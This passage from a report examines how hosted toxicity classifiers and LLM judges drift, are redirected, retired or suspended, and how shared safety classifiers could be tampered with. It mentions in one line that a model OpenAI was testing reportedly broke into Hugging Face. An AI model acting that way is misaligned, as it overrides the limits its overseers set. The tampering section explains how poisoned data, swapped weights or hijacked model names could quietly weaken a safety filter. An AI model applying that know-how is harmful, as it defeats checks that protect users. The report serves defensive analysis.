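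The dataset probably exaggerates how much milder Perspective had become. It contains about 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range. Highly toxic sentences are rare in ordinary web text, so harmless ones that the old version scored too high had a good chance of getting into the top quarter. Any new version with different errors would lower many of those scores, even if it was no milder overall. But the next two results show that Perspective also gave lower scores to text that was not selected by score.

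### Rankings that changed without new text

HELM, a Stanford University benchmark, compares language models on many tests and adds new models as they appear. It kept the Perspective toxicity scores that each model received when it was added. Its main toxicity measure is the toxic fraction, the share of a model's outputs that count as toxic. In April 2023, about six months after HELM became public, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models.

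The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, but the rank changed for 24, because a model also drops when another overtakes it. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B fell two places although its toxic fraction stayed at 9.6%. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th to 23rd, when its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

Most of the changes in score were small, but models in the middle of the table were so close together that a drop of 0.3 percentage points was enough to lift one by three places. Someone comparing two of these models could easily have picked the wrong one. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so the choice of a low-toxicity model would have been much the same with either set of scores.

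The third result concerns UDDIA, a method that adjusts a model's choice of words to make its output less toxic. Its developers reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. This metric is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Rescoring the same text with Perspective a few months later gave 23.6%. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such a large drop. Jigsaw posted some updates in an online group, but said it could not announce them all and that scores might change without notice.

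UDDIA's developers had compared it with older methods whose scores they copied from a 2021 paper. Perspective had started giving lower toxicity scores since that paper, so the copied scores made the older methods look worse than new scores would have. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything with one version of Perspective, UDDIA's toxicity relative to most of the other methods was higher than its developers had reported.

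### Old prompt scores with new output scores

Tests based on RealToxicityPrompts usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. The prompt labels are fixed, so by 2023 these tests combined prompt labels from one version of Perspective with output labels from a later one.

The "toxic" group then still contains the football club prompt and thousands of others that the new version scores as harmless. These prompts rarely lead to toxic output, so they lower the group's average, and the model looks safer than it would if one version had scored everything.

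BLOOM, an open model in HELM, has the same share of toxic outputs, to one decimal place, whether the old or the new version of the classifier scores them, so only the prompt labels affect this result.

| Labels on the prompts | Toxic outputs after toxic prompts | Toxic outputs after non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| New | 13.4% | 2.3% |

Both averages rise even though only the grouping has changed. The prompts that move from the toxic group to the non-toxic group are milder than the other toxic prompts, so removing them raises the toxic group's average. They are still more provocative than the typical non-toxic prompt, so adding them raises the non-toxic group's average.

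### Resetting the threshold

A user who notices that a classifier flags less than before can lower the threshold τ until it flags the same share again. In this invented example, τ is 0.5 and the old version flags comments A to D.

| Comment | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.20 |
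| G | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| H | 0.05 | 0.02 |

At 0.5, the new version flags only A and B. Lowering τ to 0.38 brings the number flagged back to four, a net change of zero, but the four are now A, B, E and G. Churn rises from two of the eight comments to four.

Resetting τ flags the same items as before only if both versions rank inputs in the same order around the cut-off. It also assumes that the old share of flagged items was right. If C was a false positive that the new version has corrected, keeping the count at four makes the filter flag another item instead.

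Half of the full sentences in RealToxicityPrompts originally scored 0.5 or more, but in 2023 about half scored 0.25 or more. A user who wanted to keep flagging half of them would have had to lower the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.25. Even then, the opening about the football club, which scored 0.01, would no longer have been flagged.

Sometimes no threshold restores the old share of accepted items. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. The models rated papers from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as a vote to accept. The share of accepted papers fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly drawn submissions, and by 53 points between two Gemini versions on 60 submissions. In a smaller sample, Opus 5.5 gave 21 of 24 papers a 2. A threshold of 3 accepts at most three of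 those 24 papers, and a threshold of 2 accepts them all.

Guo also asked each model for a paper's percentile among all submissions, which allows finer cut-offs. On 57 papers, the percentiles from the two Opus versions had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. The versions would therefore disagree about some papers even if each accepted the same number. Part of this disagreement is random variation, since two runs of the same version had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94. The versions have separate names, so a user could have known about the change, which an alias might have hidden.

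### Do calibrated scores keep a threshold valid?

OpenAI's current moderation model produces scores that are meant to be probabilities. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, thresholds set on this model "should work very similarly" on later versions. The announcement gives no measurements of how well thresholds carry over.

A classifier is calibrated if, among texts that score 0.4, 40% really are violations, and likewise for every other score. Two versions can both meet this standard and still flag very different amounts. Take 1,000 texts, of which 100 are violations:

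| Version | Number of texts | Score | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 200 | 0.40 | 80 |
| Older | 800 | 0.025 | 20 |
| Newer | 100 | 0.90 | 90 |
| Newer | 900 | 0.011 | 10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the older version of the classifier flags nothing and the newer one flags 100 texts. At 0.3, the older version flags 200 and the newer one still flags 100. The newer version is better at telling violations from harmless text, so its scores for the two are further apart.

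What calibration does preserve is the reasoning behind a threshold. If a missed violation costs *M* and a wrongly blocked text costs *F*, the total cost is lowest when the developer blocks everything with a probability of violation above

τ = F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold τ is 0.1, whichever version of the classifier supplies the probability. A developer who chose the threshold this way can keep it after retraining, but one who chose it to send 200 texts a day to human moderators will need a new one.

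Even the first developer needs scores calibrated for the text the product actually receives. Under the formula given earlier for Perspective, a shift in the mix of text changes what a score means. Suppose a provider calibrates one version on text with 10% violations and the next on text with 1%. A text that scored 0.8 on the first would score about 0.27 on the second, although both versions extract the same evidence from it. Changing the policies would also alter what the probability refers to. It is therefore safer to follow OpenAI's warning about recalibration.

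The move to calibrated scores itself changed results at fixed thresholds. A user posted scores for one text from the old and new models below the announcement. The harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while the graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. A developer with a threshold of 0.5 for harassment would have started flagging the text, and one with a threshold of 0.4 for graphic violence would have stopped. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, no single adjustment could have corrected both thresholds. The user also found that requests that didn't name a model still got the old scores, although OpenAI's documentation listed the new model as the default.

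### How often hosted models change

Later monitoring gives mixed evidence on how often providers change their models. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent about 3,100 Wikipedia texts to OpenAI's moderation service every week in the summer of 2025. They describe its results as constant between public updates, but the service flagged 92 of the texts on some dates and not on others. It flagged about 75 texts on average, so the overall rate may have stayed steady while individual labels changed. Dai and colleagues don't say how many of these labels changed at announced updates, so the 92 texts are not evidence of silent retraining.

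They also asked general models to repeat the texts and counted refusals. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60% without an announcement, while its rates on related topics stayed fairly stable. Each topic had only about ten pages, so the rise came from a handful of pages. It would barely change a model's overall refusal rate, but it matters a great deal to anyone who works on that subject.

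*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted language models for more than four months. Its breakdown by provider covers 180 of them and lists 37 likely changes, or about 0.9 per model per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks, which hosts open models, to zero for 19 OpenAI models. The method detects very small changes, some of which may never alter a label.

### When the new version is better

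Providers usually retrain a classifier to improve it, and Perspective's new scores for football clubs and arthropods were clearly better than the old ones. Even an improvement can change which texts a fixed threshold filters out.

Accuracy, like the share of inputs flagged, doesn't show churn, which is the share of inputs whose classification changes after an update. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a 90% accurate classifier and a 91% accurate update. Churn is 1% if the update fixes one error per 100 inputs and adds none, but 19% if it fixes all ten old errors and makes nine new ones. Users notice the nine new errors because the old classifier got those inputs right.

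Real updates often fall between these extremes. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) ran the same inputs through commercial speech, text and image classifiers between 2020 and 2022. Results shifted for more than 60% of the 63 service-dataset pairs. From 2020 to 2021, IBM's speech recognition became about 4% more accurate on spoken digits, while 20.6% of its answers changed.

After an update, Amazon's sentiment classifier changed its labels on about 10% of film reviews, and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Because the only labels are positive and negative, each change either corrected an error or introduced one, so the update corrected the labels on about 4.5% of the reviews and introduced errors on about 5.5%. Google's and Baidu's sentiment classifiers hardly changed.

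Retraining can change a classifier's confidence scores even when its labels stay the same. On the digits, the confidence of Microsoft's classifier in its unchanged answers rose by 31.7%, while its accuracy fell by 1.5%. Chen and colleagues point out that if a user sends every answer with less than 90% confidence to a person, fewer answers will be checked after an update like this, even though the classifier makes more mistakes.

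An update that helps the average user can also harm a particular one. Over the same period, Google's image classifier gained 3.7% on one dataset and lost 1% on another. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same Stanford group, found that accuracy had changed by more than 1% within a year in 12 of 36 cases, sometimes for the worse.

*SLM-Mod* (2024) compared the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o as moderators for 15 Reddit communities. When the newer version flagged a comment, it was right slightly more often (76.3% of the time, up from 73.6%), but it caught 44.7% of the comments that the communities' own moderators had removed, down from 55.7%. It missed 2,166 comments that the May version had caught. A community that mainly wanted to avoid wrongful removals might have preferred the newer version.

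Some churn is unrelated to improvement, because training a neural network involves chance, for example in its starting values and the order of the examples. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) describes how classifiers with similar accuracy can disagree about individual inputs even when they have the same design and training data. New data adds to the churn. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), retraining a classifier of molecules on a fresh batch of results changed its accuracy by 1.8 points and flipped 16.1% of its labels.

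Even if a classifier update only removed errors, results from before and after it would not be comparable unless the developer had kept the old outputs and could rescore them with the new version.

Users still have good reasons to accept updates. A forum that kept Perspective's 2020 version would still be flagging football clubs and would miss newer insults. An update becomes a problem when users can't choose its timing or check their thresholds first.

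Providers can also make updates less disruptive. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, found that training a single model to stay consistent with its earlier predictions makes it harder for the model to learn from new data. They propose keeping the old version alongside the new one and combining the two versions' predictions. In their tests on images, text and tables, this reduced churn more than existing methods did. A user of a hosted classifier could do the same, but only while the provider keeps the old version running. Perspective's users could not do this because Jigsaw did not let them call earlier versions.

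## Redirected versions, retirements and sudden suspensions

Besides retraining a classifier, which changes its scores somewhat, a provider can withdraw it. In a redirect, the provider points an old model's name at a new model, which then answers requests for the old one. In a retirement, the provider ends the service on an announced date. In a suspension, it cuts off access immediately. Most of the well-documented cases involve general language models, which many teams use as judges.

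### A dated name that changed its target

On 6 May 2025 Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most powerful model at the time. Developers had been requesting the previous version as gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, with the final digits standing for 25 March. Kilpatrick (2025) announced the release for Google in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* and mentioned near the end that the March name now pointed to the May model, "so no action is required".

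The switch happened the same day, so developers had no time to prepare, and the sentence announcing it was easy to miss. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a blog post named after the announcement, Willison (2025) describes rushing out software support for the new name before reading that sentence. He disliked that a name containing a clear date could suddenly lead to a different model.

Other developers found out when their products began to fail. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer reported that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. The new model seemed to use more tokens for reasoning. Those tokens counted towards the output limit, so some requests exceeded it and returned an error.

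*Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* later includes another developer who had received truncated answers for a week and spent hours looking for the fault in their own code. A field in each response gave the name of the May model, but the developer thought only they had this problem. They had expected a wrong model name to produce an error.

The redirect also muddled test results. On a public test of how well models recall long stories, the March version had scored 90% at 120,000 tokens. According to a developer in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, the test's chart now showed nearly identical scores for the March and May names because requests for both reached the May model. The thread also reports that the team behind Aider, another benchmark, had found a mistake in its published costs for the March model but could no longer rerun the model to correct it.

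The most serious complaint concerned an app that turned written accounts by survivors of rape and other trauma into structured reports for the police, lawyers or therapists. Users could turn off its safety filters. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, the app's developer wrote that the May model refused to engage with such accounts or answered with empty stock phrases, even with every filter off. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, which is based on an interview, appears to describe the same app. Its developer, Jack Darcy, had heard from users who got stuck during intake interviews with clients. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but did not explain the change.

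The redirect may not have caused this failure. The developer blamed the May model, and another forum user connected the failure to the redirect. If the app was already requesting the May version by name, the redirect played no part. The model itself may also have learned to refuse such text, in which case no filter setting would have helped. Either way, a team using the model to label reports of sexual violence could have lost labels for the same reason.

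The model a developer reached depended on the exact name and the platform. The redirect covered the paid "preview" name on the Gemini API. A developer in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) found that a free "experimental" name still led to the March model a day later, though Google soon paused free access. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, even the paid name still worked as before. Developers checked this by sending requests to the March and May names with settings that reduce random variation, and the text, token counts and token probabilities were completely different. In May 2025, two research teams could therefore have tested different models while both reporting that they used gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25.

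### Was "preview" a sufficient warning?

Several forum users defended Google by saying that a preview is not a finished product. The written terms were less clear. Apidog's *All Model*, a copy of Google's model page that lists the March version as current, describes previews as possibly unsuitable for production use, but it mentions swapping models "without prior notice" only for experimental models, a separate category. The developer who opened the complaint thread still accepted that previews could change or disappear without notice. They objected because the version carried a date, which other providers used to mark a fixed snapshot.

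Google probably broke no written promise, but the date in the name was misleading. For research, that is worse than having no date, because anyone who copies it into a paper believes they have recorded the version.

Eight days after the complaint, Google replied in the thread that it had heard the feedback on the stability of dated models and would take it into account. It neither offered to restore the March model nor said whether dated names would stay fixed. By September 2025, Google's *Gemini models* stated that preview models "are not stable".

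Google handled the next replacement better. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025), Google told developers about two weeks ahead that the May version would end on 19 June. Many replied that the newer version was slower or less accurate for their work, and one team expected to spend thousands of dollars rerunning its baselines. Google then postponed the date. The complaints in May had come too late for a postponement because Google had already removed the March model from the Gemini API.

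### Redirects become routine

Google has since made redirects a normal way of retiring models. On 26 February 2026, Google announced in its release notes that gemini-3-pro-preview would shut down on 9 March. That day, the name began to point to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. A developer who had read the announcement and expected errors would instead have received answers from a different model.

Redirects now affect stable models as well as previews. In July 2026, Google's naming rules promised at least two weeks' notice for previews and described stable models as ones that "usually don't change", with gemini-3.5-flash as the example of a stable name. On 8 October, Google announced that it was now sending requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash, and requests for gemini-3.7-flash, then eight weeks old, to gemini-3.8-flash.

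On 18 September Google wrote that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. Just over six weeks later, on 2 November, it gave that notice for two of them, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's notices. Since 1 December, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-2.5-flash to gemini-3.5-flash-lite.

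From 15 December, Google will redirect requests for gemini-4-argon, released in October, to gemini-4-carbon. Google warns that Carbon can use more reasoning tokens and take longer, and advises developers to check their output limits and timeouts. Those settings caused failures in May 2025, so the warning could prevent a repeat. It does not cover how Carbon's grades will differ from Argon's for teams that use Argon as a judge.

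Google handles old model names differently on its cloud platform, where a request for a retired model typically returns a 404 ("not found") error, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. A team that moves its judge from one Google service to another may therefore change what happens when the judge is retired.

### OpenAI's retirements and notice periods

On 28 April 2025 OpenAI notified developers that its older moderation models would shut down on 27 October, and recommended omni-moderation as the replacement. The same date applied to text-moderation-007, text-moderation-stable and text-moderation-latest, so choosing the numbered version or the "stable" name did not extend a developer's access.

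OpenAI had released the replacement in September 2024, so users had plenty of time to compare it with the old classifier. They had good reason to, because the two could give the same text very different scores. A developer who responded to the shutdown by changing only the model's name would have got the program working again, but with thresholds chosen for the old classifier. The resulting change in what the product blocked might have been harder to notice than the shutdown.

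OpenAI now promises the following minimum notice for model retirements, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline:

| Type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Generally available | 6 months |
| Specialised variants and image generators | 3 months |
| Previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |

Actual notice has not always matched these periods. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027, although these appear to be generally available models. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period, and it gave users of GPT-5 and o3 the full six months. In March 2023, before the current policy, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down four models, three of them older versions of its Codex code-writing models.

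OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model it plans to retire. A team that only inherited the model's labels through a dataset gets no email, and a team that runs a benchmark twice a year may not count as active. Both can find the retirement date in OpenAI's documentation, but only if they know they depend on the model.

The January retirements affect several projects described earlier. Olmo 3 used GPT-4.1 to judge some of its preference data, and an earlier version of Tucano's Portuguese dataset relied on labels from GPT-4o. The saved labels will remain, but extending either dataset with the same judge will become difficult or impossible. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated access after a shutdown, but that is unlikely to help a small research group.

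Benchmarks have a harder problem, because they need the judge for every new result. GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing benchmark that Liu and colleagues used. Once that judge is gone, the benchmark's maintainers can either regrade all the stored answers with another judge or publish new results that they cannot fairly compare with the old ones. Scores from two judges can differ widely, as the QUBRIC team found when it had to replace a retired Claude judge.

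In June 2026, OpenAI also announced that it would shut down its evaluation dashboard and the attached graders on 30 November, and told users to move to a tool called Promptfoo. A team that had built its tests there had to move its grading setup as well as replace its judge.

### What ends with Perspective

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective mainly because evolving AI capabilities have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind and because it wants to work on other problems. It will not help users migrate. It mentions that various tools take inspiration from Perspective but does not recommend one, whereas OpenAI named a successor to its moderation models.

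Jigsaw accepted requests for Perspective access and higher usage limits only until February 2026, although the service had ten months left to run. After the cutoff, a new team could not get access to check a published result. An existing user with a low limit could still score text, but perhaps not enough to repeat a large experiment.

Saved scores will remain usable after 31 December. The loss is the ability to score anything new:

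| Earlier use of Perspective | What can survive | What the shutdown prevents |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Labels on the sentence openings | Scoring a new model's continuations |
| HELM | Stored outputs and old scores | Adding new models with Perspective scores |
| Experiments on filtering C4 | The results and any saved datasets | Applying the same filter to other text |
| Quark | Any saved models | Repeating the training with the same reward |
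| ToxicChat | The existing labels | Adding messages by the same method |

Even before the shutdown, researchers often could not repeat earlier work exactly, because they could not call earlier versions of Perspective. They could still compare old and new text fairly by rescoring both with the version then running, as Pozzobon and colleagues did with HELM and UDDIA, but this did not recreate the original results.

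After the shutdown, that repair will no longer work. Anyone who finds that a toxicity comparison from 2024 mixed scores from different versions will need another classifier to redo it, unless Hartmann and colleagues' archive of scores includes the relevant texts. A new classifier can put all the models on one scale again, but it cannot show whether the ranking would have been the same with Perspective. A changed result could therefore mean that the original comparison was wrong or that the two classifiers disagree.

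Users who filter comments have until 31 December to score the same comments with both Perspective and a possible replacement and see which decisions would change. After that, they can make this comparison only with comments whose Perspective scores they have kept.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the order required it to cut off access for foreign nationals in the United States and abroad.

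The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic could not give notice without continuing to serve people the order excluded. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans the order would have allowed to keep using them.

Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic gave no date for restoring access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms and said only that it would do so as quickly as possible, so teams that bought access through them had to plan for a longer interruption.

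Suppose a team had labelled 40,000 of 100,000 documents with Fable 5 when the suspension began. It could have labelled the rest with another model, which would have mixed labels from two models, or waited without knowing for how long. Waiting would not have kept conditions the same, because Fable 5 returned with an extra classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often. If many of the documents were about software, Fable 5 would probably have labelled a smaller share of the second batch than of the first. The blocked documents would have gone to Opus 4.8, or stayed unlabelled if the team had not set up a fallback.

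The damage to classifiers and judges was probably small, since few teams could have come to rely on a model in three days. The same order would have interrupted far more work if the model had been in use for a year. Published notice periods offer little protection against such orders. OpenAI's policy allows faster retirements for safety or compliance reasons, and no provider can promise to keep serving a model after its government has forbidden it.

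### What a team notices

The cases differ in how much warning users got, how long they could compare the old model with its replacement, and what happened to later requests.

| Case | Notice | Time to compare with the replacement | What users got afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, May 2025 | Same day | None on the Gemini API | Answers from the May model |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, October 2026 | Same day | 11 weeks | Answers from Gemini 3.6 Flash |
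| OpenAI's text-moderation models, October 2025 | 6 months | 13 months | No access |
| Perspective, December 2026 | At least 10 months | No official replacement | No access |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None | No official replacement | No access for 19 days |

A team usually notices a retirement or suspension because requests stop working. After a redirect, requests keep working, and the team may notice only that some results look odd. One developer in the Gemini thread would have preferred the old name to go offline, because they would have known at once that their app was down instead of debugging it for hours.

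The delay matters most when a team stores the results. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 documents a day. If the provider retires the judge and the team misses the notice, the job fails the next morning and the team loses a day's work. If the provider instead redirects the name to a different model and the team finds out a month later, that model has already produced about 300,000 labels. The team can no longer run the old judge to see which labels would have been different. To get consistent labels, it has to relabel those documents and probably everything it labelled before the switch.

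Redirects help other products. A redirect keeps a chatbot answering its users after its model is withdrawn, possibly with a better model. Kilpatrick wrote that the May version of Gemini fixed errors that developers had complained about, and some of them liked it. A developer who wants the best available model and checks the results can reasonably welcome a redirect. But the provider makes the same choice for a judge, and changing a judge's model changes the measurement.

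A comparison period helps only if users know they need it. Developers had 11 weeks to compare Gemini 3.6 Flash with 3.5 Flash before requests for 3.5 Flash began to reach the newer model. But Google's naming rules had given 3.5 Flash as an example of a stable model, and most developers had little reason to test a replacement they had not decided to adopt.

Users can sometimes detect a redirect. In 2025, the Gemini API's responses included the new model's name, so a team that logged that field could have dated the switch precisely. The move from gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash also changes the request format, so some old programs may fail while simpler ones keep working.

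A retirement can also go unnoticed. A forum whose software publishes comments when Perspective gives no score will keep publishing them in January, without a filter. Other programs respond to an error by trying another model from a list. If nobody checks which model answered, the retirement becomes a silent redirect, even though the provider gave months of notice.

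## Tampering with shared classifiers

Anthropic deliberately placed hidden limits on Fable 5, but the company was deciding how its own product would behave. An intruder changes a classifier without the maintainer's permission and usually without its knowledge. A maintainer that doesn't know about the change can't warn anyone or answer users' questions about it.

Users may not be able to tell an intruder's change from an honest update, because the classifier keeps its name and still returns valid scores. The main difference is that an intruder can choose which errors to introduce, while an honest update's errors are scattered and a maintainer who hears about them will usually try to fix them. Suppose a filter flags 20,000 of every million documents, and an intruder alters it to pass 50 of those that explain one dangerous technique. The flagged share falls from 2% to 1.995%, a drop too small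 to notice among the ordinary differences between batches.

### Why tamper with a safety classifier?

Altering a shared classifier affects every team that uses the new version. The classifier is also often the check that would have caught the harm. If someone alters a toxicity filter to ignore abusive text, that text stays in datasets from which a working filter might have removed it.

An intruder could also make a classifier flag too much. Adding one line to a blocklist would remove a news site from every dataset that developers build with the altered copy.

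Tampering with a classifier makes no money by itself. A thief can sell stolen passwords straight away, but someone who has weakened a filter still has to get harmful text past it, and perhaps wait months for a developer to train a model on that text. The attack therefore suits a patient intruder with a specific aim.

### Where an intruder could get in

- Training data: someone who can add or relabel examples can teach a classifier to pass certain texts. The maintainer then publishes the damaged classifier in good faith. Jigsaw's public comments would have been a valuable target, because Detoxify and Dolma's toxicity filters both learned from them.
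- Stored weights: someone with write access to the repository can replace the file, and anyone without a saved copy then gets the altered version.
- The account or name: programs usually request a model by its publisher and title, so whoever controls that name controls what they receive.
- The software package that loads the classifier: an altered package could report every text as harmless without touching the weights. It could also do unrelated damage, such as stealing passwords from the machine.
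- The hosted service: an intruder in the provider's systems could change the weights or the threshold.

### Attacks and demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

None of the cases below is known to have changed what a safety classifier flags. Two involved safety tools, but the attackers used the tools to steal credentials.

The closest case is guardrails-ai, a software package for checking a language model's inputs and outputs. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of it on PyPI, the public index of Python software. According to OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project. A second entry, OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), describes the malware as a worm that steals credentials and uses them to spread to other packages. According to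 the maintainers' advisory, as cited by the security company Gurucul, the attacker had stolen an employee's access token for GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The first OSV entry reports no change to the checks themselves, though malicious code in the package could have switched them off.

Guardrails AI also runs a hub where developers can get ready-made checks, called validators. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) records a flaw in versions of its software up to 0.6.7, which ran a script named in the hub's listing whenever a developer installed a validator. A malicious validator could therefore have taken over the developer's machine, though the entry does not report any such attack.

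The other safety tool was a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which was released in April 2026 to detect and remove personal data in text (The Hacker News, 2026). In May someone copied its description almost word for word onto a Hugging Face page called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and told users to run a file that stole passwords on Windows machines. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the page topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The attacker had almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. People who had downloaded the real model from OpenAI's own page were not affected.

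An intruder can also take over a name that its owner has given up. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a model under the old model name. If the original model was gone, users had been getting errors and might have noticed. But if the publisher had first transferred the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirected requests from the old name, so they kept working. Once someone registered the old account name, the redirect stopped and users received the impostor's model without any interruption.

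Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found abandoned names of this kind in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered one for each platform, uploaded models containing their own code, and gained access to the machines that ran them. They then removed the code. A screenshot shows that the model they replaced in the Google test was a text classifier, but its name is blacked out, so it is unclear whether it was a safety classifier. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Academic classifiers are probably more exposed than most, since people change jobs and research groups close while other teams' code still requests the model. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and blocks their deployment.

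LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from one program to many companies' models, suffered two attacks in 2026. In the first, on 24 March, malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, according to its *Security Update* (2026). The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used to scan its software for security holes. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build process always installed the newest Trivy without verifying it, and so installed a tampered release. Trivy is a check that many projects share, though it is not a safety classifier.

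The malware stole credentials, and no safety classifier was involved. But LiteLLM also runs developers' guardrails on the requests it passes along, so an altered gateway could easily have changed a classifier's verdict before it reached the product. In May the campaign that hit guardrails-ai also put malware into mistralai, a package for calling the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly instead of through the package.

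The repository itself can also be a target. In July 2026 a model OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). Fadilpašić's *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had already confirmed an attack by an AI agent. Early coverage did not establish whether the intrusion changed any of the models stored there.

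These cases are only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a safety classifier. Researchers can recognise credential-stealing malware because it reads password files and contacts unfamiliar servers, whereas an altered classifier only returns different numbers for some texts. Attackers' motives probably explain part of the pattern too. In the second attack on LiteLLM, the intruder was mainly looking for keys that give access to AI models.

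### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a widely used method, changing a single weight in a classifier produces a different code, and no one knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. A match therefore shows that a file is identical to the one whose checksum the user recorded.

A matching checksum doesn't prove that the recorded file was sound. A team that first downloads a classifier after an intruder has altered it will record the altered file's checksum, and every later check will pass. If the publisher lists the checksum on the same page as the file, an intruder who takes over the account can replace both. The check also has to come from outside the download. In the fake Privacy Filter, the function that fetched the malware had a name suggesting that it verified checksums.

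After the March attack, LiteLLM published checksums for its recent releases and compared each package's contents with the public source code for that version. This comparison proves more than a checksum and would have exposed the March packages, which the intruders uploaded to PyPI without going through the official build. Classifiers have no easy equivalent, because nobody can read a file of weights the way a programmer reads source code, and retraining from the published data rarely gives exactly the same weights.

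A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Someone who registers an abandoned name cannot sign as the previous owner, so signing models would stop that attack if users accepted only files with the previous owner's signature.

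LiteLLM's second attack showed what a signature leaves open. The company had begun signing some of its releases after March. On 21 October 2026, its own system "built, signed and published" a malicious version. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack back to a mistake in May:

1. A configuration file in a public repository contained a master key. LiteLLM noticed the mistake quickly but did not revoke that key.
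2. On 10 October the intruder used it to gain control of the company's GitHub account, then stole the tokens of two engineers.
3. The intruder changed the release system to fetch the software from a malicious repository.
4. A release needed one engineer to start it and another to approve it. The intruder used one stolen token for each step.

Approval normally required a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to release updates faster. Wang notes that an intruder with full control of the account could have removed the rule anyway. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for almost two hours, and a user who checked the official signature would have found nothing wrong.

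LiteLLM has since changed its signing method so that there is no stored key to steal. The change is sensible, but it probably would not have stopped the October attack by itself, because the intruder controlled the signing system and did not need to steal the key.

A signature on a classifier proves who published the file, but not that the classifier is sound. An honest maintainer can unknowingly sign a classifier trained on poisoned data, and a maintainer's own bad update also carries a valid signature. Users of a hosted classifier can't check a signature on the file because they never receive it.

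### Safe file formats and bills of materials

Some older formats for storing weights can contain code that runs when a user opens the file. The security blog Hive Security recommends a newer format, safetensors, which is designed so that loading the weights cannot run hidden code.

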